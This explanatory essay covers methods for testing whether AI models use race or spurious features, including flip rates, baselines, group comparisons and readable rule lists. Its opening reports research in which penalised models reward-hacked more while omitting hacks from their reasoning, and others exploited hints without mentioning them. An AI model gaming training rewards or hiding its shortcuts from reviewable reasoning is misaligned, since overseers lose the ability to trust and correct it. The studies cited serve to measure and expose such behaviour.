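A developer who sees a model reasoning about a forbidden shortcut might try to stop it by adding a penalty in training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which such a penalty affected the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

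Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words about hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning left out rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number of hacks mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

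Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

But removing the penalty doesn't guarantee that models will disclose the cues they use. Young reports that in Anthropic's experiments, training that rewarded only outcomes led models to exploit hints more, yet they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

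Google's run concerned shortcuts in training tasks and private reasoning rather than race and explanations written for users, so it can't show why the hiring models never mentioned race. But developers put similar pressure on what models write about social groups. Ramineni and colleagues note that training on human preferences mainly teaches models to avoid openly biased language. If a bank trained its model until no explanation mentioned an applicant's race, it would have to examine the loan decisions to find out whether the model still used race.

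## Which tests show reliance directly?

A bank that wants to know whether its model uses race can skip the explanations and experiment on the decisions. The simplest experiment changes one feature in an application, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the decision changes. Researchers call such a change a flip. Over N cases,

flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)]

where f is the model, xᵢ is a case, xᵢ′ is the same case with only the suspect feature changed, and the bracket counts 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. If 4 out of 200 applicants get a different decision under a different name, the flip rate is 2%.

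For a model that always gives the same output for the same input, one flip proves direct reliance, but it doesn't test for indirect reliance. A flip rate of zero is weaker evidence that there is no direct reliance, because changing the name might lower an applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.7 without crossing a cut-off of 0.5. A tester who can see the scores should compare those too. The rate also doesn't show direction, since ten flips that all go against Black applicants count the same as ten flips split evenly.

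### How often language models flip

Language models complicate the test because a trivial edit, or no edit at all, can change their answers. The tester therefore needs a baseline.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) presents ICE-Guard, a test with 3,000 short cases from ten fields such as hiring, lending and sentencing. Each case has two versions that differ in a demographic cue ("James Smith" becomes "Jamal Washington"), the authority of a source (a Harvard study becomes a community college study), or framing ("95% survived" becomes "5% died"). In February 2026, Basu and Chakraborty ran about 300 pairs on each of 11 models. As a baseline, they used 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, and about 5% of the decisions on those pairs flipped.

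| What changed | Average flip rate | Average without finance | Highest rate in any field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic cue | 2.2% | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| Authority | 5.8% | 3.9% | 22.6% (finance) |
| Framing | 5.0% | 3.3% | 20.4% (finance) |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that researchers have focused too narrowly on demographics. But the averages for authority and framing barely reach the baseline, and both fall below it without finance (the third column is calculated from their rates by field). The finance cases are also debatable. In one, a company's figures stay the same, but the "buy" rating comes from either JP Morgan's top analyst or a retail investor's blog. A sensible investor might well give the analyst more weight. A flip shows that the model uses a feature, but it takes a separate argument to show that the model shouldn't use it.

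The low demographic rate is hard to interpret because the control pairs were probably not comparable to the real ones. If changing a comma or a synonym flips 5% of decisions, changing a name should flip roughly as many even in an unbiased model, but it flipped fewer than half as many. Three of the models changed their decisions in only 1.1% to 1.3% of all cases, across all types of change, so 5% is too high a baseline for them.

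A better baseline uses the same models and cases. *Framing Matters* (2026) compares reframed prompts with paraphrases that keep the original framing. In two of its three conditions, reframing flipped more answers than paraphrasing, by 21 and 9 percentage points. In the third, which made the story more vivid, there was no difference.

The baseline should also fit the type of decision. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a clinical agent that changed its action when researchers reran the same prompt, 2.2% of the time for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% of the time for decisions about controlled substances. A flip rate of 10% would be strong evidence for intensive care decisions but no evidence for controlled substance decisions, because it is below the rate from rerunning the prompt.

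Basu and Chakraborty also built 200 pairs from the charges, ages and records of real defendants in the Florida data. When they changed the name or race, GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 15 of the pairs (7.5%). That is about twice the 3.7% they found for invented criminal cases, but the 3.7% combines results from 11 models. The confidence interval for the 7.5% runs from 4.6% to 12.0%, which includes the 5% baseline. They don't report how many of the 15 changes went against Black defendants.

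Young and Matthews took more care over noise in their own audit, published in November 2026. In the larger of its two studies, they tested 17 models in 24 configurations on cases of patients in pain. Each case appeared under eight identities (four races by two sexes), and they compared each of the others with the white man, using the same case and random seed. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Pain ratings were equivalent to within one point out of ten. The evidence on opioids is less precise, and the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The models differed far more from one another, with the share of responses that gave the white man the high opioid dose ranging from 6% to 93%.

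Comparing many groups at once can make chance variation look like a disparity. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFairBench* that they made this mistake in an earlier draft. They had divided the gap between the highest and lowest average scores among six groups by the typical difference between two runs of the same prompt. The ratio was about 2.4, which they read as a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers from a normal distribution are, on average, 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers, so chance alone would produce nearly all of the apparent disparity.

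Even a well-measured flip may not be caused by race alone. Names also suggest social class and can be more or less familiar, and Morla and colleagues accept that their test measures the response to all of these together. Using several names for each group helps to rule out the peculiarities of any one name, but not a class difference between the groups of names.

### When changing race changes nothing

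A model that uses only neighbourhood never changes its prediction when a tester changes race. In the earlier example, 90% of one group and 10% of the other live in the north, and the model gives a 1 to everyone there. Its flip rate for race is zero, even though the share of people given a 1 differs by 80 percentage points between the groups.

The tester could instead change each person's race and also give them the neighbourhood of a randomly chosen person from the other group. The decision then flips whenever the new neighbourhood differs from the old one, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. So the same model has a flip rate of 0% or 82%, depending on whether the tester thinks neighbourhood should change along with race.

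### Can anyone change only a person's race?

Some scholars think this choice exposes a mistake in the whole approach. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to treating race like a drug that an experimenter gives to otherwise identical people. Researchers can change the names on applications, but Kohler-Hausmann argues that slavery, segregation and other institutions created race as a social status, and that this status affects what a person's other characteristics mean. On this view, even if two people of different races match on those characteristics, they are not otherwise the same. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, give the example of a résumé that lists Howard University. If the applicant's race changes from Black to white, the degree stays on the page but its social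 significance changes.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the objection to admissions figures from Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, but the gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A causal analysis estimates what would happen if an applicant's sex changed but the choice of department did not. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumes a "sex-on-its-own" that exists apart from such patterns, when many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it means socially to be a woman. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a similar problem for explanations given to individuals. Telling Nora that she would have got the loan if she were not Latina assumes that there could be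 a Nora who is not Latina but is otherwise the same.

Weinberger (2023) gives the most useful reply in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. Résumé experiments change a signal of race, such as a name, rather than race itself. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity affects a painting's price. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The test works even though the value of authenticity is a social convention. Similarly, a researcher can accept that race is socially constructed and still learn something by changing a name.

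This reply works particularly well for computer models. A program receives only a file, so we can ask whether its output depends on the entry for race without a theory of how the applicant's life would have differed if they were of another race. The objection is stronger against concluding from a flip rate of zero that a model doesn't discriminate.

Weinberger concedes that some cases are harder, such as redlining, where lenders avoid whole neighbourhoods, or an employer firing a man for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept the job, which suggests sex discrimination. But a woman married to a woman would also have lost it, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation instead. Choosing the right comparison requires a view about what the category of sex includes and why the law protects it. The choice between 0% and 82% is similar.

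Mossé and colleagues suggest stating openly which lower-level features, such as names or education, count as parts of race, then testing the effect of changing them. This would show where the disagreement lies without settling it. The critics' position may be fairly close to this one. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* says that researchers can test for discrimination empirically if they defend their assumptions about what race is and what treatment is fair.

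### Comparing groups and breaking the link

Comparing selection and error rates by group would immediately flag the neighbourhood model. The comparison requires only past decisions, a record of each person's group and, for error rates, the outcomes. Participants in the loan experiment saw figures of this kind. But as the dispute over COMPAS showed, a gap between groups doesn't identify the feature that caused it, and a model can rely directly on race without producing a gap.

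Auditors often have no record of race and estimate it from surname and address. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines the distortion this can cause. In the neighbourhood model, estimating race can make the measured gap too small or too large. If the groups are equally large and the estimate is right for 80% of people, with mistakes unrelated to where they live, the measured gap shrinks from 80 points to 48. If the auditor instead guesses race from neighbourhood alone, the model gives a 1 to everyone the auditor labels as group A and a 0 to everyone else, so the measured gap grows to 100 points.

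For a spurious feature, the corresponding check is to test the model on data where the feature no longer predicts the label. Rudin describes a network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicates the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. A tester could collect images in which healthy and sick patients are equally likely to have had a portable X-ray, and see whether accuracy falls. If new data are unavailable, worst-group accuracy on the old test set, described earlier, provides much of the same information.

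A fall in accuracy on data from elsewhere doesn't prove which feature was responsible, because other things usually change too. Accuracy may not fall at all if the new labels share the bias of the old ones, as with biased arrest records.

### Proposing shortcuts, then testing them

With the exception of new data from elsewhere, these tests need someone to suspect a feature first. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK, which asks a language model to propose suspicious patterns in text, also filters the proposals and tests them by experiment. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it started with 5,000 examples and narrowed the patterns down like this:

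| Stage | Patterns left |
|---|---|
| Proposals from the language model | 625 |
| After removing duplicates | 395 |
| After checking the code that detects each pattern | 301 |
| After merging patterns that pick out similar examples | 172 |
| After selecting the best that predict a label in two separate parts of the data | 10 |
| Confirmed by experiment on BERT | 9 |
| Confirmed by experiment on RoBERTa | 6 |

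In the experiment, one language model rewrites an example without the pattern, a program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is preserved. A pattern is confirmed if removing it reliably lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label. The largest effect was for sentence pairs that share more than two words, where removing the overlap lowered the probability of "follows" by 15 percentage points on average.

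Neither model appeared to use the pattern described earlier, with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, though it multiplies the odds of a contradiction by ten, the most of any pattern. The experiment may have had too few examples to detect its use, since the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions. Removing it lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, more than for two patterns that the paper counts as confirmed on BERT.

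The edits also sometimes change the correct label. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, the original label still applied to 94. A model that relied only on meaning would rightly change its answer on the other six, which could lower the average probability by up to 6 points. The smallest confirmed effects were only slightly larger, at just under 7 points.

Film reviews served as a control. Words of praise and criticism strongly predict the label, but none of the 13 testable patterns had a significant effect. This is the hoped-for result, because a model that understands the review should give the same answer when a rewrite replaces "excellent" with other praise.

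On toxic comments, UNMASK confirmed all ten of its patterns on both classifiers. Six of them contained identity terms, and together these covered every group the dataset labels except "male" and "female", six of eight, although UNMASK was not given those labels. Retraining BERT's final layer on examples balanced for nine of the patterns raised its worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and lowered its average accuracy by only 1.6 points.

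### Models simple enough to read

Rudin argues that for serious decisions, people should avoid models that need this much investigation. An explanation that matched a complicated model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. A model that people can read doesn't have this problem. The three-rule list for predicting rearrest, described earlier, comes from an algorithm that looks for the rule list with the smallest value of

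share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule prevents at least one error per hundred cases. The resulting list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data.

Short models also reduce clerical mistakes. If each entry on a form has a 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

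For data in tables with meaningful columns, Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, and reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. The argument is less convincing for text, since BERT was more accurate on the hotel reviews than the model that adds up word weights. Rudin was also writing in 2018, before language models could make decisions from a whole résumé, which a short rule list cannot do.

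Basu and Chakraborty tested a compromise in which a language model fills in a short form and a fixed, readable rule makes the decision. The process that fills in the form still can't be read. The method lowered the flip rate from 6.0% to 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but raised it from 3.7% to 6.2% for GPT-5.2.

Another obstacle is that a company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin thinks only policy can solve this. One proposal is to ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good readable model exists. A weaker proposal would make companies report how accurate readable alternatives are.

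People might also game a model they can read. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, such as becoming a better credit risk. That is reasonable for credit scores but not for detecting fake reviews, because someone writing a fake review who learns that "Chicago" counts against it can delete the word, and the review will still be fake.

Reading a model also reveals little about proxies. The first of the three rules applies only to men, so a reader can see that the model relies directly on sex, and can also see that race is not an input. But the third rule flags everyone with more than three prior offences. If 30% of one racial group and 15% of another have that many, it flags members of the first group twice as often. A reader cannot learn this from the rule, or learn how much of the difference in records comes from policing. The formula for the federal prison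 tool PATTERN is also public, but finding that it overstated the risk of Black men relative to white men required the records of thousands of released prisoners.

Which test is appropriate depends on what someone means by "use" and on what they have access to.

| Test | What it can establish | Access needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a simple model | Whether the feature is an input, and direct reliance | The complete formula | Which permitted features act as proxies |
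| Flip test | Direct reliance | The ability to run the model on edited cases | Proxies that the tester leaves unchanged, and cases nobody tried |
| Comparing groups | Unequal results, which may come from indirect reliance | Past decisions and group labels, plus outcomes for error rates | The feature responsible, and direct reliance that leaves the rates equal |
| Data with the link broken | Reliance on a spurious feature that causes errors | The ability to run the model on suitable labelled cases | Features that still predict the label, including through biased labels |
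| UNMASK | Direct reliance on patterns in text that nobody suspected | Training examples and the model's probabilities | Patterns too rare to test or too vague to write as code |
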